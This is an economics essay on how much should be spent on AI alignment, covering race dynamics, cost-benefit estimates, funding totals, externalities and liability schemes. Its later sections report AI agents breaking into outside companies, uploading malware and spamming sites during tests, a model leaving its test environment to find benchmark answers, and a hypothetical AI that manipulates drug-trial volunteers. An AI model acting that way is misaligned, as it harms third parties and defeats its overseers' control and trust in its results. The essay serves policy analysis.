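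On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI backed the effort, saying that the world may need to pace AI development "at some point in the future" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

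In September, Amodei went further and called for slower development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary and does not limit the speed of development, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

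Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government action to slow AI could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The concern is reasonable, because large companies can more easily afford to comply with new rules than new competitors can. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* suggests letting AI companies collude to slow the race, though it acknowledges that this would raise their profits and might make them dangerously powerful.

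Defenders of the shared-danger objection said that developers caught in a race would publicly support a slowdown, and leading developers have now begun to do so. This counts against the objection, but not decisively, since fear, self-interest, or both could lead a company to support a rule that binds its rivals. Public support for a slowdown also requires little of a company until a binding rule takes effect.

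## How does spending on alignment compare with estimates of what would be worth spending?

Race models predict that developers will spend too little on alignment, but they don't give the dollar amount that would be best for society. Estimating that amount requires a value for the lives at risk, a probability of catastrophe, and, hardest of all, a guess at how much a given sum would reduce that probability.

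### Jones's estimate

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. They infer the figure from what people pay, or give up in wages, for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Charles Jones (2025) applied this value to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, spreading that amount over the years until then comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. The calculation ignores future generations.

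But spending may not remove all of the risk. In Jones's main case, no amount of money can remove more than half of the 1% risk. As in the basic model, the removable part falls exponentially with spending, and spending a whole year's GDP would halve it, cutting the total risk to 0.75%. The danger arrives once, after ten years. Jones found that the best policy was to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this result.

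| Assumption changed | Jones's best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

These percentages look too high, even by Jones's own figures. Jones values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP. Jones calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but weighs only one year's cost against the lives saved.

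When all ten years of cost are included, the best amount in the main case is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents of benefit. The amounts in the other rows also fall to zero, except the last, which falls to 4.9%. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though these estimates were not specifically for the next ten years.

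The estimates of zero optimal spending depend on the shape of the curve. Jones's curve is fitted to a sum the size of US GDP, about $31 trillion, so it is weak evidence of what a much smaller sum could do. On that curve, the first $10 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 900,000. If the most promising projects are funded first and lower it by more than that, some spending is worthwhile even at a 1% risk.

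Jones also gives a rougher rule that doesn't depend on one curve. The total worth spending equals the value of the lives at stake, times the risk, times the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious figure for that percentage is 0.01%, which means that doubling the budget would cut a 1% risk only to 0.993%. At $10 million each, 330 million American lives are worth $3,300 trillion. Multiplying by 1% and then by 0.01 gives $330 billion, or $33 billion a year for ten years. Jones expressed the same result as 1.8% of GDP, which is about right for the ten-year total but ten times too high as an annual figure.

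To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn from wide ranges. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones raised the upper limit on the initial risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. The simulations share the main case's error, so the corrected averages would be lower and more runs would give zero.

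In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify". In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the best amount was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and described it as "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The $33 billion figure is a safer benchmark than either, and it still excludes lives outside the United States.

Jones's comparison with Covid-19 is simpler. Americans cut their economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones did not claim that 4% was the right amount, and noted that the pandemic was short. In 2020, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

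People's behaviour during Covid is better evidence of how much they value survival than of how much they would contribute to a common defence. Staying at home immediately lowered a person's own risk, whereas paying for alignment research barely changes it, so even someone who values survival highly may free ride.

### How much risk would people accept for growth?

A society can also reduce the danger by using AI less and giving up some growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) assumes that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life in the United States is currently worth about six times a year's consumption, so a 1% chance of extinction is equivalent to an expected loss of about 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so another year of AI is worth the risk. As people get richer, they value their lives more, and they should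 stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion. At 1, each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction; at higher values, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk accepted |
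|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the best choice is to stop immediately in all three cases. But people may accept much more risk if AI also cures diseases. According to Jones's slides, even someone with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a 25% chance of extinction to halve death rates, because it matters little to them whether cancer or AI kills them.

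Jones wondered in the slides whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than other people. If so, a founder might accept a 33% risk on behalf of a public that would accept 2%, even if the founder counted everyone's death as fully as their own. But Jones also expects poorer people to be more willing than richer people to gamble on growth, so some third parties may want faster development than a wealthy developer does.

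### The case for government spending

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley asked whether the US government's ordinary cost-benefit rules would justify a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimated that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and assumed that it would reduce by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

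Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

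The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defended it by asking readers to imagine many worlds consistent with what we know today, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They thought a reduction of 0.5 points was more likely. Nobody can test either number, although their other assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the package. They also assumed that spending would be far more effective than Jones did, whose curve implies that $400 billion would reduce the risk by less than 0.005 points.

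Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package would go to pandemic defence, and AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion over the decade. By the same method, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. They chose the $10 billion figure as part of a list of feasible programmes, so it isn't an estimate of the most that would be worth spending.

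### What do funders and developers spend?

The clearest figures are for philanthropy. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory of grantmakers, add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026.

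Many of these entries are best guesses, and the same money can appear twice when one funder gives through another. They also cover more than alignment; the OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. But spending has clearly grown. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

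Government spending is harder to add up. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that it overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU began funding the field, but philanthropy has grown so quickly that this may no longer be true. Some individual sums are small. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, and said this helped make the fund one of the largest for independent alignment research.

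Developers probably spend the most on alignment, but the published figures don't list it separately. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, but that total includes both training new models and making them safe. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety in its share filing. Investors may see such spending as a cost, which gives a company a reason not to advertise it.

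OpenAI has published one relevant figure, for the computing power it uses on monitoring. After its agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, it extended its automatic monitoring of models that use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, Sam Altman also said that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no amount.

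All these sums are small compared with the cost of building AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures that Fortune reported in October. The philanthropic total is about $1 for every $400 of that. However, the capital spending includes data centres for other purposes, and alignment researchers use some of the same machines.

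### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." The team was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, the team never received anything close to that amount and executives repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, within days of its two leaders' resignations.

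One of those leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn's other sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to their claims. They disagreed about the cause. Most said the shortage worsened after Ilya Sutskever, the other leader, lost influence by voting to fire Altman in November 2023, but one said the team had lacked chips from the start.

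One source said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year. On a loose reading, OpenAI could have kept the promise while giving alignment a shrinking share of its computing power.

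Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by promising more safety work, focused on testing models under development rather than on theories about future ones, but staff kept leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI* that by August 2024 nearly half of the company's staff who had worked on long-term AI risks had left within several months.

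### Why the totals are hard to compare

There is no agreed definition of alignment work. OpenAI lists monitoring and alignment as separate safeguards, so its 20% monitoring cost may not belong in an alignment budget. It also applies its alignment techniques throughout ordinary training, where the same run can make a model both more honest and better at its tasks. Counting every such run would put developers' alignment spending in the billions, while counting only research with no commercial use, which customers give developers little reason to fund, might yield a very small figure.

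A shortage of trained people could also limit what more money achieves. The funder bulletin lists two full-time AI safety staff at the OpenAI Foundation, who would each have to give out $125 million in 2026, and 70 at Coefficient Giving, who would each give out about $14 million. Hurried grants may go to weaker projects. But the Superalignment team was short of chips, not people, so extra money would have helped it.

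AI systems now do part of the research, so counting staff also understates the effort. In September 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If agents can do good alignment research, a developer can improve safety by using more computing power, without finding more experts, which would make additional spending more effective. But the same agents also speed up the development of more dangerous models, which increases the need for alignment.

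### Does the gap survive sceptical assumptions?

Figures for developers' alignment budgets are missing, but a rough upper guess is $10 billion a year. This assumes that five companies each spend $20 billion a year on research and development, about what Anthropic's first-half spending implies, and devote a tenth of it to alignment. Adding philanthropy brings the total to about $12 billion.

| Annual amount | $ billion |
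|---|---|
| Philanthropy expected in 2026 | 1.8 |
| Philanthropy plus the guess for developers | 12 |
| Jones's rough rule, with costs spread over ten years | 33 |
| Amount Jones called straightforward to justify | 100 |
| 1% of US GDP | 310 |

Even on the generous guess, spending is about a third of the $33 billion benchmark. It would still fall short if the risk, the value of a life or the effectiveness of spending were half what Jones assumed, since the benchmark would then be $16.5 billion. The gap disappears under the most sceptical reasonable assumptions. At a risk of 0.1% over the decade, the benchmark falls to $3.3 billion, and developers may already be spending more than that. Valuing every life in the world at $1 million would raise that figure only to $8.2 billion. If nobody knows how to turn money into safer systems, the right amount of additional spending is zero whatever the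 risk.

Anyone who thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least 1% and that alignment research reduces it a little should conclude that the world spends too little on that research. The case for spending more is much weaker for someone who doubts both claims.

Externalities could explain the whole gap. Under Jones's rough rule, the best budget is proportional to the losses the payer counts. A developer that valued its own staff's survival at $5 trillion, as in the earlier example, would spend $50 million a year to prevent extinction, compared with $33 billion for the country. Developers probably spend more than $50 million, because alignment also sells products and prevents smaller accidents, and because some of their leaders care about other people.

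Disagreement about the danger could produce a large spending gap even without an externality. A developer that cared about every American equally but put the risk at 0.1% would spend a tenth of what Jones's figure of 1% implies. Since either disagreement or an externality could produce a shortfall, spending figures alone cannot show how much each contributes.

Externalities between companies and the public do not seem to be the only cause of underspending. The US government is supposed to count the lives of all its citizens, yet Shulman and Thornley found that it spends too little on preventing catastrophes even if only Americans alive today matter. Part of the reason may be an externality between countries. In one of their examples, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States more than the country would gain, but would be worthwhile for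 a group of countries that shared the cost.

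## Where does the comparison between insecure software and catastrophic AI break down?

Like a camera maker, a frontier developer decides how much to spend on protection, and other people bear most of the loss if it spends too little. But the two differ in how often the harm occurs, what causes it, how many companies are involved, why people founded those companies, and how much good their products do. Some of these differences strengthen the argument that developers underinvest in protection, and others weaken it.

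### A catastrophe may come without a claims record

Software losses recur, so people can learn from them. Insurers more than doubled their prices within a year of heavy ransomware losses, and lawmakers could point to the Mirai botnet when they banned shared default passwords. Some of AI's everyday costs are just as visible. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that an Ohio utility told households to expect bills $27 higher in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Ohio's regulator now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less.

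A catastrophe might happen only once, with nothing similar before it. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The probability of twenty years without a catastrophe is 82% if the first expert is right and 98% if the second is. After twenty such years, someone who initially found the two equally credible would give the second only a 55% chance of being right. An insurer would still not know whether to charge $10 million or $1 million a year for $1 billion of cover.

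Underinvestment is more likely in AI safety than in software security, because the corrections that slowly reached software makers all followed visible damage. The basic externality model also understates the problem because it treats a 1% chance of losing everything like a small certain loss. Society can spread the cost of hijacked cameras over many people and years, but it cannot do that with extinction.

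Smaller AI incidents could provide a partial record if developers reported them. After one of its own incidents became public, OpenAI said in a statement that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). But even a complete record might be little help in judging the largest risks if a catastrophe would come from abilities that today's models lack.

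### Harm without a criminal

Criminals have to hijack insecure cameras to build a botnet, so society can choose between securing the cameras and arresting the criminals. A misaligned AI system can do harm without an attacker. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Arrests could not have prevented that. In this respect misaligned AI is closer to factory smoke, which also does harm without an attacker, than insecure cameras are, and preventing the harm depends more on the developer's care.

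A camera maker can blame the hacker, but a developer whose own system breaks into another company during a test has nobody else to blame, so its φ should be larger. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling an agent "rogue" can give developers an excuse. They want investigators to examine how managers designed the test as well as how the model behaved.

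Misuse lies between the two. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the police can pursue the attacker, and the developer is in much the same position as a vendor whose software the attacker exploited. The comparison with software works best here, although a capable model can supply skills the attacker lacks, while a hijacked camera supplies only a machine. A safeguard against misuse is also less valuable if the attacker can switch to a rival's model, a problem that doesn't affect safeguards against misalignment because there is no attacker.

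### A few developers, until they publish their models

Mirai ran on devices from many makers in many countries, and no single government could regulate them all. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator can inspect them individually, and six AI and chip companies signed one accord at the White House. The people at risk still number in the billions, so a government has to bargain for them, but bargaining with a few developers is much easier than with thousands of manufacturers. Having so few developers makes the externality easier to correct, though it doesn't increase the share of the loss that they bear.

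Concentration also has a disadvantage. A fault in one widely used model can reach all its users at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did.

Open-weight models weaken the advantage of having few developers. Their developers publish the model files, which anyone can run and modify. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that this leaves the developer less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. The developer also cannot recall copies already downloaded, much as a new password law leaves cameras sold before it took effect in use.

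Open-weight models are no longer far behind closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Once an open-weight model is public, safety depends on everyone who runs it as well as on the company that trained it.

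### Benefits that developers don't capture

Outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, but they also receive much of the benefit when AI goes well. A developer that charges $20 for a service worth $100 to the customer keeps a fifth of its value. If the service helps to discover a drug, patients who never paid the developer gain too. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. A benefit to others this large is an argument for more AI, and perhaps for subsidising it.

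However, how much AI to build and how carefully to build it are separate decisions. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion disaster, the developer spent $1.6 billion on alignment, when the best amount for society was $3.9 billion. Suppose the model also brings society $100 billion in benefits. After subtracting alignment spending and expected losses, which are $10 billion at the developer's level of care, society gains $88.4 billion at that level and $95.1 billion at the best level.

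Society should therefore want this model with or without the additional care, but the care still makes society $6.7 billion better off. That gain would be the same if the model were worth $1 trillion, because society receives the model's benefit at either level of spending. So the size of the benefit doesn't affect the best amount to spend.

The answer changes when taking care means delaying a model, because delay also postpones the benefits. In an earlier example, a one-month delay cost the developer $560 million. If the developer keeps only part of the model's value, the same delay costs society more than that.

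| Who is deciding | Cost of one month's delay | Smallest cut in the chance of a $5 trillion disaster that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with $500 billion to lose | $0.56 billion | 1 in 900 |
| Society, if the developer keeps all the value | $0.56 billion | 1 in 9,000 |
| Society, if the developer keeps a fifth | $2.8 billion | 1 in 1,800 |
| Society, if the developer keeps 2% | $28 billion | 1 in 180 |

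In the last case the developer is too willing to wait, because it bears 10% of the loss from a disaster but only 2% of the loss from delay. In general, a developer waits too little if its share of the possible harm is smaller than its share of the benefit, and too long if its share of the harm is larger.

The earlier example valued extinction at $8,200 trillion. At that value, a delay that costs society $28 billion is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least about 1 in 290,000, but the developer would still delay only if the reduction were at least 1 in 900. Uncaptured benefits are therefore a serious objection to delays meant to prevent a large but limited disaster, but a much weaker objection to delays meant to prevent extinction.

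### Companies founded to reduce the risk

The basic model assumes that a company cares only about its own losses, which may be wrong for AI developers with a declared public purpose. People don't start camera companies to protect websites from botnets, but OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of making AI benefit humanity, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with a stated focus on safety.

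Suppose a developer weighs each dollar that others lose as heavily as w dollars of its own. Its effective share of the loss then rises from φ to φ + w(1 − φ). If w is 0.1, the effective share for the $5 trillion disaster rises from 0.1 to 0.19, and the remaining risk falls from ten times the social optimum to about five times. For extinction, the effective share rises from 0.00006 to about 0.1, and the risk falls from 16,400 times the optimum to about ten times.

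When the possible loss is enormous, even modest concern for others can therefore matter far more than the threat of lawsuits. Of the five differences, this one could weaken the comparison with cameras the most. But nobody knows how large this concern, w, is or whether it survives competition. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received close to the computing power the company had promised. Sincere concern can also make a company hurry, if its leaders believe the world is safer when they are ahead.

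### The patching work that AI-found flaws leave to others

How developers treat outsiders today is some evidence of how much weight they give outsiders' losses. AI has made flaws in other people's software much easier to find, but people still have to check and fix them. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

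The number of known software flaws has also grown quickly. The security company VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the main public catalogue of flaws in 2026 through November 9, nearly double the roughly 48,000 for all of 2025.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives partner organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also runs its own searches of open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The table combines counts from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard with one from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

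| Flaws in open-source software, at November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after checking | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that check | 3,225 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Fixed, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |

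The last two figures differ because VulnCheck counts only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic also counts fixes from maintainers who never answered its report, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains. VulnCheck compares its 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which is unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. A better measure is the share of reported flaws that were patched, which is 629 of 5,087, or 12%. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ends its critique with an advertisement for its products.

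But VulnCheck is right that the backlog is growing. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic's total rose by nearly 12,000 findings, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

Checking a report takes time even when there is nothing to fix. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed findings and ended up with one minor flaw, KIberblick reports. Of 34 later reports to curl that are now public, VulnCheck counts 19 that the project rejected as not being security flaws, six that it confirmed as low in severity, and nine that were still pending. Inflated ratings make it harder to decide what to check first. In one analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

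Anthropic acknowledges, in a report quoted by longform.social, that several maintainers were "severely capacity constrained" and that some had asked it to slow down. A finder that checks more of its own findings leaves less work for others. KIberblick, a small flaw-finding service, verifies every finding before reporting it and says that projects have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. KIberblick has an interest in comparing itself with Anthropic, and careful checking is much easier with 120 findings than with 38,000.

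Anthropic has made faster progress on its own systems, where it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is 29 times the number of patches in outside projects. The two kinds of issue may not be equally difficult, but the basic model predicts this contrast, since Anthropic bears the cost of a break-in to its own systems and has the staff to prevent one.

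From January 2027, Anthropic plans to publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90 under its earlier policy. Unlike a software vendor, a volunteer maintainer has no share price to protect and may have less time to write the patch.

Still, these reports impose a different kind of burden from botnet traffic. The flaws existed before Anthropic looked for them, and a criminal with a similar model might have found them first. The maintainer does the work of patching them, which benefits everyone who uses the software. The immediate danger may also be limited, since VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic.

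### When models under test reach outside systems

Benefits to outsiders are harder to find in the incidents that AI models have caused during testing. OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties besides the two companies its agents broke into in July, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some of its agents posted material on other people's websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam" and the owners may have to clean up. By late September, OpenAI had also found 53 cases of agents putting users' images on image-hosting sites through unlisted links. It has since worked with the sites to remove most of the images.

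The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests affected three organisations. Horne (2026) reports in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* that one model uploaded malicious software, which ran on 15 systems before it was removed. Anthropic blamed a failure of containment. In August, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 model also left its test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online.

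Victims may not know whom to hold responsible. A website's volunteers can delete strange posts without learning whose agents wrote them, just as the owner of a website flooded with traffic may not learn whose cameras sent it. OpenAI is looking for more cases by reviewing its past tests month by month, so outsiders depend on the company to report what it finds.

AI developers have a reason not to disclose incidents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported the takeover. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them not to talk about it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

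Hugging Face did know whom to blame, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27. The $100 million is not an estimate of the damage, so it cannot be used to calculate φ.

OpenAI has nevertheless faced consequences for the incident. It paused some training, and Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Few camera makers have faced that much scrutiny over a botnet. Much of the pressure came after the incident involving Hugging Face, a well-known company that could identify the developer responsible.

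### Free scans and a weakened model

Developers also give outsiders protection that they could have kept or sold. Anthropic scans eligible open-source projects at no charge, and projects can choose to receive reports without waiting for human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says this option is meant for projects that can already keep up with serious reports. According to Anthropic, Mythos found a flaw, now patched, that would have let a criminal run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The patch made the bank's customers safer, and they paid nothing for it. The public counts also leave out flaws that Glasswing's partners find and repair in their own products.

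These projects also advertise what Anthropic's models can do, and Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, wondered whether Glasswing was mostly marketing. Outsiders benefit from the patches whatever the motive, but a company that cared only about profit might offer free scans too, so the scans are only weak evidence of how large w is.

Moonshot's decision is better evidence, because the company made its product worse at finding and exploiting software flaws. Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks while keeping general coding skills. The released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. Moonshot said it did not want to publish a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The cuts also make the model less useful to defenders,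 who need the same skills to find flaws in their own software.

Moonshot probably gave up little business, because the model still performed well at ordinary coding. The company may also have had governments in mind. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before, and the White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned chips.

The cuts also reduced the danger by less than the 9.5-point drop suggests. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so a criminal who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can download that instead. The uncut version would have raised the highest score among open models by only 4.8 points, and preventing that rise is the most Moonshot could achieve alone.

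## Which measures could make AI developers bear more of the risk?

Moonshot chose to weaken its model, but its rivals did not have to do the same. Wider liability, compulsory insurance, taxes and direct rules could give every developer a reason to be cautious. Developers would pay insurance premiums and taxes before any accident, whereas they would owe damages only afterwards, when they may be unable to cover them.

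### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make developers pay for disasters that their systems could have caused but didn't. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. When a smaller accident reveals the same danger, courts would therefore add punitive damages to the compensation for the victim's losses.

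In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But nobody could have been sure that a system that deceives people would do no greater harm, so Weil would add the expected cost of the worse outcomes to those damages.

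Suppose 100 such accidents, or "warning shots", are likely for every disaster that costs $1 trillion. The developer responsible would then pay $10 billion in extra damages for each warning shot. A developer whose model has a 1% chance of causing the disaster should expect one warning shot on average, and so $10 billion in extra damages. That equals the disaster's expected cost, 1% of $1 trillion, so the developer's φ is 1 even though it might pay nothing after the disaster.

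This works only if the developer can pay each award. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said current insurance policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion. The table compares that limit with $500 billion, the most a developer could lose in the earlier examples.

| Warning shots per disaster | Largest disaster covered, at $10 billion per accident | Largest disaster covered, at $500 billion per accident |
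|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 billion | $5 trillion |
| 100 | $1 trillion | $50 trillion |
| 1,000 | $10 trillion | $500 trillion |

The last column is generous because it assumes a developer could pay $500 billion repeatedly, when a developer that had paid it once could not do so again. Even on that assumption, the payments would cover extinction, valued earlier at $8,200 trillion, only if there were 16,400 warning shots per extinction.

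Weil accepts that the plan would work poorly if warning shots were rare. Warning shots in which models break out of tests no longer seem rare. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs (cited in Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). But a system that behaved well until it could seize control would give no warning.

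A developer might also get rid of the warnings without removing the danger. In the example, a safeguard that halves the number of warning shots saves the developer $5 billion whether or not it makes the disaster less likely. Weil discusses this problem in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the plan. The extra damages would apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. A court would then have to estimate how much those measures would have reduced the larger risk, as well as the size of that risk.

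Such estimates could vary enormously. In the interview, Weil imagined a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. At $1 million per life, the expected harm is $100 million from the first risk and $8.2 billion from the second, so almost the whole award depends on the probability of extinction, about which experts disagree widely. Weil replied that juries don't have to be accurate in each case, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. This is a good answer if juries' errors are random, but if most juries share a bias, the average award will be wrong too.

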